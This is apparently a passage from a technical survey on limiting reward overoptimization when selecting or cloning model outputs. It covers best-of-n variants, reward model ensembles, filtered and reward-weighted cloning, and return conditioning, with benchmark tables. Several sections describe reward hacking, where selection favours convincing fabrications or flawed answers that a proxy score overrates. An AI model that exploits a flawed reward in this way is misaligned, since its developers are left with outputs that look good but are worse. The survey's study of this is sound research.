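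In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 answers to one prompt and a proxy that matched the true reward except in its top 5% of scores, where higher scores meant lower quality. From about n = 50 onward, soft best-of-n with the tuned temperature gave about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n. With trained reward models, soft best-of-n kept quality at its peak as n grew. If a proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting ignored it and sampled from the imitator. If quality has more than one peak, HedgeTune could settle on a lower peak or even on a low point.

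### A chi-squared penalty

In best-of-n, a larger n both improves the chance of drawing a good answer and makes selection sharper. Huang and colleagues separate the two effects in a method called InferenceTimePessimism. Its target is the distribution that maximizes

E_π[s] − β · χ²(π‖π0), where χ²(π‖π0) = ½ · (E_π[π/π0] − 1)

The chi-squared divergence χ² grows with the average density ratio, whereas KL divergence averages the ratio's logarithm. It therefore charges much more for making a rare output very common. The optimal distribution is

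π(y) = π0(y) · max(0, (s(y) − λ)/β)

Outputs that score below the cutoff λ get no weight. Above the cutoff, weight rises linearly with the score rather than exponentially. The method samples approximately from this distribution in four steps.

1. Draw n answers from the imitator and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which their average weight is 1.
3. Go through a second batch of n answers one at a time, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight.
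4. Return the first accepted answer, or one further random sample if none passes.

Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β = 0.02. The cutoff is then 0.8, so the method never returns an answer from the bottom 80%. An answer at the 90th percentile becomes 5 times as likely as under the imitator, and an answer at the top becomes 10 times as likely. The method accepts one answer in ten on average, so it usually stops early in a large batch.

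The guarantee still holds as n grows because β, not n, determines how far the outputs move from the imitator's. If D is the average density ratio over the selected outputs, the average error in their scores is at most √(D · MSE), where MSE is the score's mean squared error on ordinary samples. For best-of-n, D = n²/(2n−1), or about n/2, so this limit rises with n. In the example above, D stays at about 6.7 however many answers the method draws. If the typical error (√MSE) is 0.01, the limit is 0.026 at any large n, versus 0.71 for best-of-10,000. Extra draws only bring the actual outputs closer to the intended distribution.

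With the best β, the shortfall against a better policy is at most a constant times √(C · MSE), where C is the coverage coefficient introduced earlier. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a much smaller shortfall. Reducing the root-mean-square error by a factor of ten reduces this bound by the same factor, but reduces the best-of-n bound by a factor of less than five. Choosing the best β requires knowing C and the MSE. Quality can still fall as n grows if it starts above the guaranteed level.

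A KL penalty doesn't work as well here. Its exponential weights can produce density ratios as large as exp(R/β), where R is the range of the scores, and rejection sampling then takes impractically many draws. With a chi-squared penalty, the ratio never exceeds R/β + 1.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on the GSM8K math problems, with Phi-3-Mini generating up to 8,192 answers per problem. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer.

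| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the weakest scorer, the method prevented a loss but produced no clear gain, since the margin of error on the 0.9 is about as large as the figure. With the two best scorers, it made little difference. The comparison also favors the method, because the researchers chose the best β for each case but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They suspect the gaps are small because answers are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already nearly optimal in that setting.

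### A cap on the density ratio

Sriraman and Block's simpler rule draws n candidates, keeps the top n/M by score (rounded up), and returns one of these at random. If n is no larger than M, this is ordinary best-of-n. With many more candidates, it becomes Taylor's quantilizer with q = 1/M. Selection never makes an output more than M times as likely, so the error term in their bound on the win rate depends on M and no longer grows with n.

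In the earlier example, where one sample in 1,000 had a flaw that the score rewarded, best-of-1,000 had an average quality of −2.3. Choosing at random from the top fortieth of the same 1,000 candidates raises the average to about +1.4. The average stays there with 10,000 candidates, because flawed samples never make up more than 4% of the output. The developer still has to choose M (here 40), and a much larger M would bring the problem back.

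Sriraman and Block also criticize the chi-squared method. For any factor c, they construct a case in which its win rate falls short by at least c times as much as the capped rule's, even when both use their best settings. They add that in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly beat the chi-squared method or matched its accuracy with fewer samples. They expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice where developers don't need protection at large n.

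*From Curiosity to Caution* argues that the chi-squared method is too conservative because it limits departures from the imitator whether or not the scorer is likely to misjudge the unusual answers. Adam Block co-authored both the chi-squared method and the two papers that criticize it.

### Correcting the scores

In an earlier approach, described in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a larger reward model to stand in for true quality.

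Ensembles that used the lowest score or the disagreement penalty showed no overoptimization up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. Averaging the scores failed when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, since one member's mistakenly high score can raise the average. At the largest n, the ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

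An ensemble of reward models cannot detect a mistake that all its members make. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but some reward hacking remained because all the members made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows formally that adding members averages out their independent errors but leaves any bias they share.

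The method called caution, from *From Curiosity to Caution*, needs only one reward model. It trains a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers from the imitator. On an unfamiliar kind of answer, this predictor makes larger errors. The corrected score is

s(y) − λ · (prediction error on y)²

where λ now sets the size of the penalty. The researchers trained the predictor on answers to GSM8K problems and tested it there and on two harder sets. The table gives accuracy at n = 512 with Llama-3.2-3B writing the answers and OASST scoring them.

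| Test | Score alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

Much of caution's gain over plain best-of-n on GSM8K comes from avoiding the decline at large n. When each method used its best n, plain best-of-n reached 79.3% and caution reached 82.6%. On the harder tests, the reward model's scores were so misleading that it was better to ignore them and choose the most familiar answer.

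The penalty depends on how unfamiliar an answer is, not on whether it is wrong, so a correct but original answer may get a large penalty and a typical wrong answer gets almost none. In one example, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 answers was long, wrong and missing the required answer format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. Some of the improvement may therefore come from filtering out badly formatted answers. A more accurate predictor can do worse, because it also learns to reproduce the features of unfamiliar answers.

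*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) combines several scorers, which can include reward models and the probabilities that language models assign to an answer. SLOP stands for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool". Each scorer gets a weight fitted to known answers, and the system either takes the candidate with the highest weighted total or samples one, with higher totals more likely to be chosen. A scorer that is wrong more often than chance can get a negative weight, so its errors still help the selection.

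On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues used four small language models to score answers and fitted a weight for each model's score on 200 problems with known solutions. Choosing the answer with the highest weighted total beat the best of the simpler scoring rules by 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points when one of the three weaker models wrote the answers, but gave no gain when the strongest, Phi-3.5-mini, wrote them. For answers by the weakest model, Phi-3.5-mini's score got by far the largest weight, so the improvement there depended heavily on having a stronger scorer.

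Wang and colleagues also calculate that m equally reliable scorers, whose errors are normally distributed with correlation η, are equivalent to m/(1 + η(m−1)) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, any number of scorers is equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

### Tests on the robot

Khattar and colleagues tried soft selection on their 60 robot tasks, still with 75 candidate movements per decision. They set the temperature to a fraction of the typical spread of scores among the candidates. The table compares plain best-of-75 with the most successful temperature they report for each error.

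| Error in the scorer | Temperature | Safe completion | Attempts with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm too unresponsive | 1/16 of the spread | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm too responsive | 1/8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Noisy positions | 1/2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

Safe completion rose by about 4 points under the first two errors and hardly at all under the third. Chance can easily shift such a difference by 3 points, and picking the best of four temperatures makes the gains look larger. The two highest completion rates exceed the 49.8% that plain selection achieved with an accurate scorer. Part of the improvement may be luck, or always taking the top score may be a poor rule even when the predictions are right, since the score covers only the next five steps.

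Khattar and colleagues also recalibrated SLOP by refitting the relative weights of safety and progress. When the arm in the scoring simulator was too responsive, soft selection safely completed 43 of 50 attempts at the hardest tasks near people with the new weights, compared with 34 with the old ones. Across all the test tasks with that error, safe completion rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%. When the simulated arm was not responsive enough, refitting lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% and raised violations from 3.2% to 5.1%. Each of the two fits used only 90 decisions from three tasks.

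With noisy positions, the fitted weight on safety was zero. The noise made the safety predictions so unreliable that ignoring them improved the average reward in the fitting data. Safe completion rose from 45.5% to 47.7%, but violations also rose, from 8.5% to 9.2%.

### Finding where the score is wrong

Suppose a scorer gives the same candidates the same scores in two situations. In one, the top 1% are the best answers, and in the other they are convincing fabrications. Any rule that uses only the candidates and the scorer selects in the same way in both, so any protection it gives in the second situation lowers answer quality in the first. Telling the two apart requires outside information about where the score is wrong, which none of these methods can generate. HedgeTune and SLOP get it from true labels. InferenceTimePessimism and the capped rule need an estimate of how large the errors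 are, while caution relies on the assumption that unfamiliar answers are the overrated ones.

Khattar and colleagues could refit their weights because they had an accurate simulator to compare against. A developer with such a simulator would normally use it to choose the movements, unless it was too slow to run on every candidate.

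## Cloning only the best demonstrations, or weighting them by reward

Developers can also select before training the imitator, by choosing which demonstrations it learns from. A company might have a million recorded drives, each scored for speed and comfort, but no safe way to test new driving policies on the road. It could then use *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns from a fixed set of recorded behavior and rewards, without new trials. The simplest methods keep the imitation loss and change only how much each demonstration counts.

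### The weighted loss

These methods minimize

L(π) = −Σ wᵢ · ln π(aᵢ|xᵢ)

where aᵢ is the action that a demonstrator took in situation xᵢ, and wᵢ is its weight. With plenty of data and a flexible enough model, the result is

π(a|x) = p(a|x) · w̄(x,a) / Z(x)

Here p(a|x) is how often demonstrators took action a in situation x, w̄(x,a) is the average weight of those recordings, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the general selection formula applied separately in each situation.

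*Filtered behavioral cloning* ranks whole trajectories by their return, the total reward collected along the way, and trains a policy only on those above a threshold. The trained policy reproduces the action frequencies in the trajectories that were kept.

*Reward-weighted regression* keeps all the data and weights each example by its reward, transformed to be non-negative while preserving the ranking. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, developed it to teach robot arms to move the hand along a path. Gradient methods were too slow for this, and random search could produce commands too erratic for a physical robot. Their method repeatedly tries movements, weights them by reward and fits the policy to them. After about two hours of training, a simulated arm with three joints used almost the same motor commands as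 the mathematically optimal controller. On a fixed dataset, the method can't try new movements, and training converges to the data distribution multiplied by the reward, as Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) note in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*.

Raw returns are a poor guide when some situations are easier than others. A chess player in a nearly lost position may find the best move and still lose. The *advantage* of an action corrects for this:

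A(x,a) = Q(x,a) − V(x)

The advantage of taking action a in situation x is A(x,a) = Q(x,a) − V(x), where Q(x,a) is the expected return after taking that action and V(x) is the expected return averaged over the demonstrators' actions in that situation. If a move raises the chance of winning from 4% to 10%, its advantage is 0.06, however the game ends. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) has two supervised steps. The first trains a network to predict V, and the second imitates the recorded actions with weights exp(A/β). With accurate advantages, the policy converges to p(a|x) · exp(A(x,a)/β) / Z(x), which has the same form as the KL-regularized policy. *Critic Regularized Regression* lists several other methods that use estimated advantages to select the best recorded actions.

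### An example with three actions

Suppose demonstrators in one situation choose action A 60% of the time, B 35% and C 5%, and the recorded rewards are 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The table shows the policy each method converges to. The last column assumes that the recorded reward for C is wrong and its true reward is 0.

| Method | A | B | C | Average recorded reward | Average quality if C is worth 0 |
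|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone all data | 60% | 35% | 5% | 1.45 | 1.30 |
| Weight by reward | 41% | 48% | 10% | 1.69 | 1.38 |
| Exponential weights, β = 1 | 31% | 50% | 19% | 1.88 | 1.30 |
| Clone the top 10% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| Exponential weights, β = 0.25 | 0.4% | 11% | 88% | 2.88 | 0.23 |

Using advantages instead of rewards wouldn't change the exponential rows, because subtracting the same V from every reward cancels out within a single situation. The choice matters when the data cover several situations. If another situation always gives a reward of at least 5, a filter on raw reward would keep demonstrations from that situation before any of these.

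If the recorded rewards are right, stronger selection is better throughout the table. If C is overrated, mild weighting still helps a little because it also moves probability from A to B. Strong weighting, however, then makes the policy much worse than plain cloning.

### Why this is optimization

Once the demonstrations and weights are fixed, the training is ordinary imitation. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, use a well-known inequality from reinforcement learning to explain why it still raises expected reward. Let R(τ) be 1 if trajectory τ succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let q be the share of recorded trajectories that succeed.

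1. The expected reward of a policy π is the average of R over its own trajectories. It can be rewritten as an average over the recorded ones: J(π) = E_p[(π(τ)/p(τ)) · R(τ)]. This requires that every trajectory π produces could also have come from the demonstrators.
2. For every positive number u, u ≥ 1 + ln u, with equality only at u = 1. Setting u = π(τ)/p(τ) gives J(π) ≥ E_p[R(τ) · (1 + ln(π(τ)/p(τ)))].
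3. Failures have R = 0 and drop out, which leaves

J(π) ≥ q · (1 + E_kept[ln π(τ)] − E_kept[ln p(τ)])

where E_kept is the average over the successful demonstrations. Only the middle term depends on π, and it is the log-likelihood that filtered cloning maximizes. Every improvement in the imitation of the successful demonstrations therefore raises a lower bound on expected reward. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) repeat the derivation in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*.

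The bound is exact when π = p and becomes looser as the policy moves away from the demonstrators. Suppose 10% of demonstrations succeed and success depends only on the actions taken. A perfect clone of the successful demonstrations would always succeed, but the bound guarantees a success rate of only 0.1 · (1 + ln 10), or 33%.

A loose bound can also favor the wrong policy. In Qin and Springenberg's example, a player pulls one of two levers. The left lever wins half the time and the right lever always wins. If the demonstrators choose at random, two thirds of the successful pulls are on the right, so filtered cloning pulls right two thirds of the time and wins 83% of games. Always pulling right would win every game, but the bound for that policy is minus infinity because the policy gives zero probability to the successful pulls on the left.

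Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by multiplying each successful demonstration's weight by how much more likely it is under a recent version of the policy than under the demonstrators. In effect, this applies the same filter repeatedly to the same data. With the levers, the odds in favor of the right one go from 2:1 to 4:1, then 8:1, and so on. They used a clipped version of these weights to train a language model on 1,000 worked solutions. It solved 66.7% of the problems in a 30-problem mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% for ordinary fine-tuning, a difference of three problems. Later comparisons were less favorable. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) reports that one small model scored 5.1% on a standard mathematics test with the weighted version and 8.7% with ordinary fine-tuning.

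*On the Generalization of SFT* proposes a different weight, the model's own current probability of the demonstrated text. Zhu and colleagues present a proof that this too gives a tighter bound, but the proof compares the bounds after dropping constants that differ between them. With the constants restored, only the ordinary bound is exact at the start of training. They also found that this weighting can make a model drift. After training this way on 10,000 medical questions, a Llama model's average accuracy fell from 31.4% to 29.2%. Adding a KL penalty for drifting from the original model raised it to 42.0%, compared with 33.4% for ordinary fine-tuning.

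### Selecting among human StarCraft games

*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) tested offline methods on StarCraft II, a strategy video game in which two players build armies and fight over a map. The data came from about 1.4 million games between players in the top 22%. Each game gives two demonstrations, one from each side. The table shows how often clones beat the strongest built-in opponent that has no unfair advantages.

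| Training data | Demonstrations | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,776,466 | 84% |
| Players rated above 6,000 | 64,894 | 65% |
| Their wins only | 32,447 | 51% |
| All, then fine-tuning on wins by players rated above 6,200 | 21,836 in the second stage | 89% |

Training only on the best players made the clone much worse. A shortage of data probably explains much of this, since training on a tenth of the full dataset nearly matched the full win rate, but training on much smaller sets did not. Training on all players first and then fine-tuning on the best games avoided the problem. Mathieu and colleagues trained only one model per setting, so some of the 5-point gain over plain cloning may be chance. But in a broader test against several opponents, the fine-tuned clone also had a higher Elo rating than the plain clone (1485 against 1380), which implies that it would win about 65% of games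 between the two.

The best offline reinforcement learning agents did even better, with ratings of 1548 to 1578. They too started from cloning and then used estimates of how likely each position was to lead to a win. Advantage-weighted regression did not improve on cloning. The final version of the original AlphaStar, which also learned by playing new games and used far more computation, had a rating of 2968.

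### Cloning compared with offline reinforcement learning

Qin and Springenberg collected results on using recorded runs to teach simulated bodies to move. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert. AWAC is a form of advantage weighting, while CQL and IQL are offline reinforcement learning methods that guard against overrating actions missing from the data.

| Task | Clone all | Clone top 10% | AWAC | CQL | IQL |
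|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, replay data | 36.6 | 40.6 | 40.5 | 45.5 | 44.2 |
| Hopper, replay data | 18.1 | 75.9 | 37.2 | 95.0 | 94.7 |
| Walker, replay data | 26.0 | 62.5 | 27.0 | 77.2 | 73.9 |
| Half-cheetah, expert data | 55.2 | 92.9 | 42.8 | 91.6 | 86.7 |
| Hopper, expert data | 52.5 | 110.9 | 55.8 | 105.4 | 91.5 |
| Walker, expert data | 107.5 | 109.0 | 74.5 | 108.8 | 109.6 |
| Ant in a small maze | 54.6 | 62.8 | 56.7 | 70.1 | 86.7 |

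The replay data come from an agent's whole training history, so they contain many poor runs. The "expert" data are probably mixed too, since one of these sets is labeled "medium-expert" in an appendix and plain cloning scores only about half as well as an expert on two of them. Cloning only the top 10% of runs beat cloning everything in all seven tasks. It also slightly beat CQL on the expert data, where a filter can find plenty of excellent complete runs. CQL and IQL did better on the replay data and in the maze. AWAC never beat the simple filter, so a more refined weighting may not help if it depends on poor estimates.

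Results with robot controllers are mixed. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that the offline method Cal-QL failed to produce a working starting policy on its own, and that the system ConRFT combined it with cloning. It also reports that the robot model OpenVLA handled changes in the meaning of instructions and in how movements play out better after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, but didn't handle visual changes better. The model made new attempts during the reinforcement learning, so this result doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better on fixed recordings.

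### What filtering throws away

A strict filter can leave too few demonstrations to learn a task. In a simulated kitchen where a robot arm handles objects in a set order, Qin and Springenberg's cloned policy scored 62.5 when it learned from all the successful demonstrations and 28.9 when it learned from only the top 5%. Training first on a larger, less successful dataset and then on the top 5% gave a score of 45.6. Giving extra weight to the best of the selected runs raised the score to 58.2.

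Filters also tend to remove recoveries from mistakes. A driver who drifts toward the edge of the road and steers back may get a low score for the drive, but those few seconds show what to do near the edge. A model trained only on flawless drives has no examples of this correction in its data, even though its own small errors will sometimes take it near the edge.

Failures also contain information about what to avoid. Le Roux and colleagues examine the obvious way to use it, training the model to make failed answers less likely. But the training objective then has no upper limit. The model can keep improving it by pushing the probability of a single failed answer toward zero, which eventually ruins the model. Discarding failures keeps training stable but leaves the policy closer to the recorded behavior. As a compromise, they reduce a failure's weight as the model becomes less likely to produce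 it.

A filter that ranks whole trajectories also can't combine the good parts of different ones. Suppose a trip has two legs, and a fast leg earns 1 point while a slow one earns 0. Half the demonstrators drive the first leg fast and the second slowly, and the other half do the reverse. Every trip earns 1 point, so the filter ranks them all equally. A clone whose driving on the second leg doesn't depend on the first drives each leg fast half the time and still averages 1 point.

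Offline reinforcement learning can do better by estimating the value of the halfway point. That value is 0.5, because half of the drivers go fast from there. A fast first leg is worth 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 points, and a slow one is worth 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. The learned policy drives both legs fast and earns 2 points, although no demonstrator did so. Advantages computed from each trip's total return would not reflect the benefit of a fast first leg, since every total is 1.

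### When the reward is wrong

A misspecified reward affects filtered cloning by changing which demonstrations are chosen, as with the overrated action C. Even a correct reward can be a poor proxy for the skill shown in a demonstration. Winning is the goal of StarCraft, but Mathieu and colleagues point out that the winner of a game between two weak players would consistently lose to the loser of a professional game. Matchmaking pairs players of similar skill, so about half the demonstrations at every level are wins. Keeping only the wins would remove half the data and leave the mix of skill levels almost unchanged. The successful fine-tuning selected demonstrations by the players' ratings as well as by wins.

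Exponential weights are as sensitive to a single absurd score here as they were with the nonsense answer. With β = 1, one demonstration wrongly recorded with a reward of 20 has as much weight as 24 million demonstrations with a reward of 3. *GFT* (2026) shows that fine-tuning on a demonstration is equivalent to reinforcement learning where the reward for reproducing it exactly is 1 divided by the model's current probability of doing so. The imitation loss therefore doesn't discount an overrated demonstration, even if the model assigns it a very low probability.

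Filtering and weighting protect against overestimated values mainly by scoring only actions that someone took. StarCraft offers about 10^26 possible actions at each step, and a learned value estimate will be far too high for some that the data don't cover. When Mathieu and colleagues used a search method to find high-value actions during training, the policy quickly collapsed to a few actions whose values were overestimated. In another experiment, they trained a policy using value estimates that were updated to match the policy as it changed, and its win rate rose at first and then fell. It stayed high when they used fixed estimates of how well human players did from each position.

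A reward error can still do damage if the recordings contain examples of it, since a filter that keeps a fraction q of the recordings can make those examples up to 1/q times as common. For the StarCraft fine-tuning data, that limit is 127. The change can be larger in particular situations. If the filter keeps only one in 1,000 recordings that pass through a situation, an action that people took there once in 1,000 times can become the only one the model learns.

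## Asking a cloned policy for a high return

Developers can keep all the demonstrations instead of discarding the weak ones, tell the model how each one turned out, and ask for a good result when they use it. This method, also known as return conditioning, makes reward an input to the model rather than something the model predicts. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) traces the idea to 2019, when Jürgen Schmidhuber called it *upside-down reinforcement learning*.

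1. At every step of each recorded trajectory, add up the reward from that step to the end. Call this total g.
2. Train a model to predict the recorded action a from the situation x and the total g, by minimizing −Σ ln π(a|x,g).
3. In use, enter a high value for g. After each action, subtract the reward received and enter the remainder.

If a developer asks for 100 points and the first action earns 3, the next request is for 97. The best-known version, Decision Transformer (2021), uses the type of network used in language models and takes the recent history of requests, situations and actions as input. A simpler version, RvS (reinforcement learning via supervised learning), uses a small network whose only inputs are the current situation and the average reward requested per remaining step.

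### The policy that results

With unlimited data, the model learns how often demonstrators who earned g from situation x had taken action a there. The probability of taking a and then earning g is p(a|x) · P(g|x,a). Dividing by the overall probability of earning g from x gives

π(a|x,g) = p(a|x) · P(g|x,a) / P(g|x)

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) derive this result in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* and describe it as a reweighting of the demonstrators' behavior. The result is the general selection formula with weight w = P(g|x,a) and average weight Z = P(g|x). Since P(g|x,a) is at most 1, the density ratio is at most 1/P(g|x).

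The result is the same as cloning only the demonstrations that earned exactly g, except that one model handles every value of g. In the previous section's example, demonstrators chose actions A, B and C 60%, 35% and 5% of the time, with recorded rewards of 1, 2 and 3. A policy asked for 3 always chooses C, which gives it a KL divergence of 3.0 nats from the demonstrators. If C's true reward is 0, that policy earns nothing, whereas it would have chosen B and earned 2 if asked for 2.

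### When a high return was luck

Return conditioning can also fail when every recorded reward is correct. Paster and colleagues use a game with three actions, which the demonstrators choose equally often. The table shows what happens when a developer asks for a reward of 1.

| Action | Average reward | Chance of earning exactly 1 | Share in the data | Share when asked for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
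| Sure reward | 1 | 100% | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Small gamble | −2.5 | 50% | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Large gamble | −5 | 0% | 1/3 | 0 |

The policy gambles a third of the time and averages 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · (−2.5) = −0.17, although it could get 1 every time by not gambling. More data would not help, because the formula is already for unlimited data. The training examples for a request of 1 include the small gambles that won but not those that lost, so the gamble always wins in these examples.

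This failure fits regressional Goodhart, though Paster and colleagues do not discuss Goodhart's law. The return of a single trajectory is the proxy score, the average return from acting that way is the true quality, and luck is the noise between them. Asking for a return of 1 still beats cloning all the data, which would average −2.17.

Asking for a high return can also make the policy worse than plain cloning if some actions depend more on luck than others. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, one action always gives a reward slightly below 1, while the other rarely gives 1 and otherwise gives 0. Suppose the sure reward is 0.99, the gamble wins 1% of the time, and demonstrators choose each action equally often. Cloning them earns 0.50 on average. A policy asked for a return of 1 always gambles, because only gambles earned 1 in the demonstrations, and it averages 0.01.

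Asking for 0.99 would solve that problem, but sometimes no request does. Suppose one action wins 1 point 99% of the time and another wins it 1% of the time, but the demonstrators choose the better action only 1% of the time. Each action then accounts for half of the recorded wins, so when asked for 1, the policy picks the worse action half the time.

Paster and colleagues prove that a policy trained this way can reliably meet a request only if the request carries no information about luck. More precisely, selecting only the trajectories that achieved the requested result must not change how likely each environment response appears.

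Their remedy, ESPER, first sorts trajectories into groups that indicate how the player acted but do not help a second network predict the environment's random responses. It then replaces each trajectory's return with the average return for its group. Finally, it trains the policy to predict actions from these averages. If each group in the gambling game contains one kind of action, asking for a return of 1 now leads only to the sure reward.

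Paster and colleagues tested the method on this game and two others. In Connect Four, the opponent neglected the rightmost column 20% of the time, and some recorded games came from a player that always used that column. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, the player earned 1 point for creating a tile worth 128. The table shows the best average return for each method, where 1 is the maximum. CQL is one of the offline reinforcement learning methods from the previous section.

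| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper is inconsistent about Decision Transformer's result in Connect Four, giving 0.80 (about 90% wins) in one place and a maximum of 0.2 (about 60%) in another. ESPER did better than either figure. In a test with up to 5 million recorded steps, using all the data instead of 5% helped ESPER but brought return conditioning no closer to its target. However, ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its training is sensitive to the settings.

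### Asking for more than the data contain

If no demonstrator earned the requested return, the formula divides zero by zero. A trained network still produces an action, but the data don't determine which one. Developers often make such requests because they want a policy that outperforms its demonstrators.

*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) examines how a cloned policy performs as the requested return rises. Performance typically rises with the request up to about the best recorded return, then drops sharply. This resembles extremal Goodhart, although the paper does not use the term, because the relationship between requested and achieved return breaks down beyond the recorded range.

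The researchers used the same kind of simulated walking and running tasks as in the previous section, scored on the same scale, and asked every policy for an expert's return. They developed the CWBC remedy themselves.

| Training data | RvS | Decision Transformer | RvS with CWBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium-quality | 16.2 | 42.5 | 42.2 |
| Half-cheetah, replay | −0.4 | 34.5 | 40.4 |
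| Walker, replay | 54.0 | 53.4 | 72.8 |
| Average of nine datasets | 64.6 | 66.7 | 76.5 |

When asked for expert performance on the half-cheetah replay data, RvS did no better than random actions, which score 0. Plain cloning, which isn't given a target return, scored 36.6 on this task in the results that Qin and Springenberg collected.

Decision Transformer's performance did not drop as sharply, apparently because its network can produce actions without using the requested return. When Nguyen and colleagues prevented this by merging the requested return and the situation into a single input, its performance also fell quickly for requests beyond the recorded range.

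CWBC gives trajectories with high returns more weight. For RvS, it also takes the top 5% of trajectories, raises their recorded returns to values at or above the dataset's maximum, and trains the model to predict the same actions. This teaches the model to imitate the best trajectories when the requested return is higher than any in the dataset.

A simpler solution is to cap requests at the highest recorded return. But the request that worked best for RvS varied from 80% of the recorded maximum on one walker dataset to the full maximum on two others. To find the right value, a developer would need to try out the policy, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

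### A guarantee and its three conditions

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return conditioning achieves the return the developer requests if three conditions hold. Their theorem covers tasks with H steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step.

- *Coverage:* from every starting situation, at least a fraction α of demonstrations earn the requested return.
- *Near-determinism:* each action has a standard result in each situation, and anything else happens with a probability of at most ε.
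- *Consistency:* the request falls by the reward received at each step.

With unlimited data, the average shortfall then satisfies

requested return − achieved return ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

The factor 1/α appears because rare returns are more likely to be flukes. The chance of at least one unusual result in H steps is at most εH. If only a fraction α of demonstrations earned the requested return, unusual results could account for up to εH/α of that fraction. Each could lower the policy's return by up to H points, which gives the main term, εH²/α. The limit k/q on a quantilizer's hidden cost also comes from dividing by the fraction selected.

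In a 10-step task where one action in 10,000 has an unusual result, the shortfall is at most 0.12 points if 10% of demonstrations earned the requested return. If only one in 1,000 did, the limit rises to 10.02 points, and the theorem guarantees nothing because the most the task can give is 10.

With unlimited data and a fully deterministic environment, ε is zero and the policy achieves any return that some demonstrators earned. With a finite dataset, a small α also means few examples to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task where asking for any whole number of points below H/2 favors the worse first action, because demonstrators more often reached those totals by taking it. Only a request above H/2 favors the better action, and at most one demonstration in 10^(H/2) earns that much. For a 20-step task, we would need about ten billion demonstrations to expect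 one that does.

Methods that estimate values step by step, such as CQL, need only examples of the individual steps, not complete trajectories with a high return. In the previous section's two-leg trip, every driver earned 1 point, so a request for 2 has no matching example in the data, even though the data include a fast drive of each leg.

### Asking robots for better-than-usual actions

The robotics company Physical Intelligence used a related method to train a successor to π0.5, the robot controller that Khattar and colleagues tested. In π*0.6, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) replaced the requested return with a label based on the advantage. They first trained the model on demonstrations, then improved it in four steps.

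1. The robot attempts a task, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.
3. This network's predictions give an advantage for each recorded movement. Movements above a threshold for the task get the text label "Advantage: positive", and the others get "Advantage: negative". Operators' corrections always count as positive.
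4. The model learns to imitate all the movements, with the label as an extra input. In use, the label is set to positive.

A raw return includes all the luck between an action and the end of the attempt. An advantage estimated over a shorter stretch replaces the rest of the attempt with a prediction, which averages out later luck. Luck within the stretch remains, so in the gambling game, a winning gamble would still get a positive label because it earned more than average.

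Positive labels are also common, so asking for one stays within the data. If 30% of the movements recorded in some situation are positive, conditioning on a positive label makes each movement at most 3.3 times as likely. Because the label applies to every decision, this limit compounds over a long task, as it does with best-of-n at every step. But choosing step by step lets the policy combine good stretches from different attempts, which conditioning on the whole return generally can't do.

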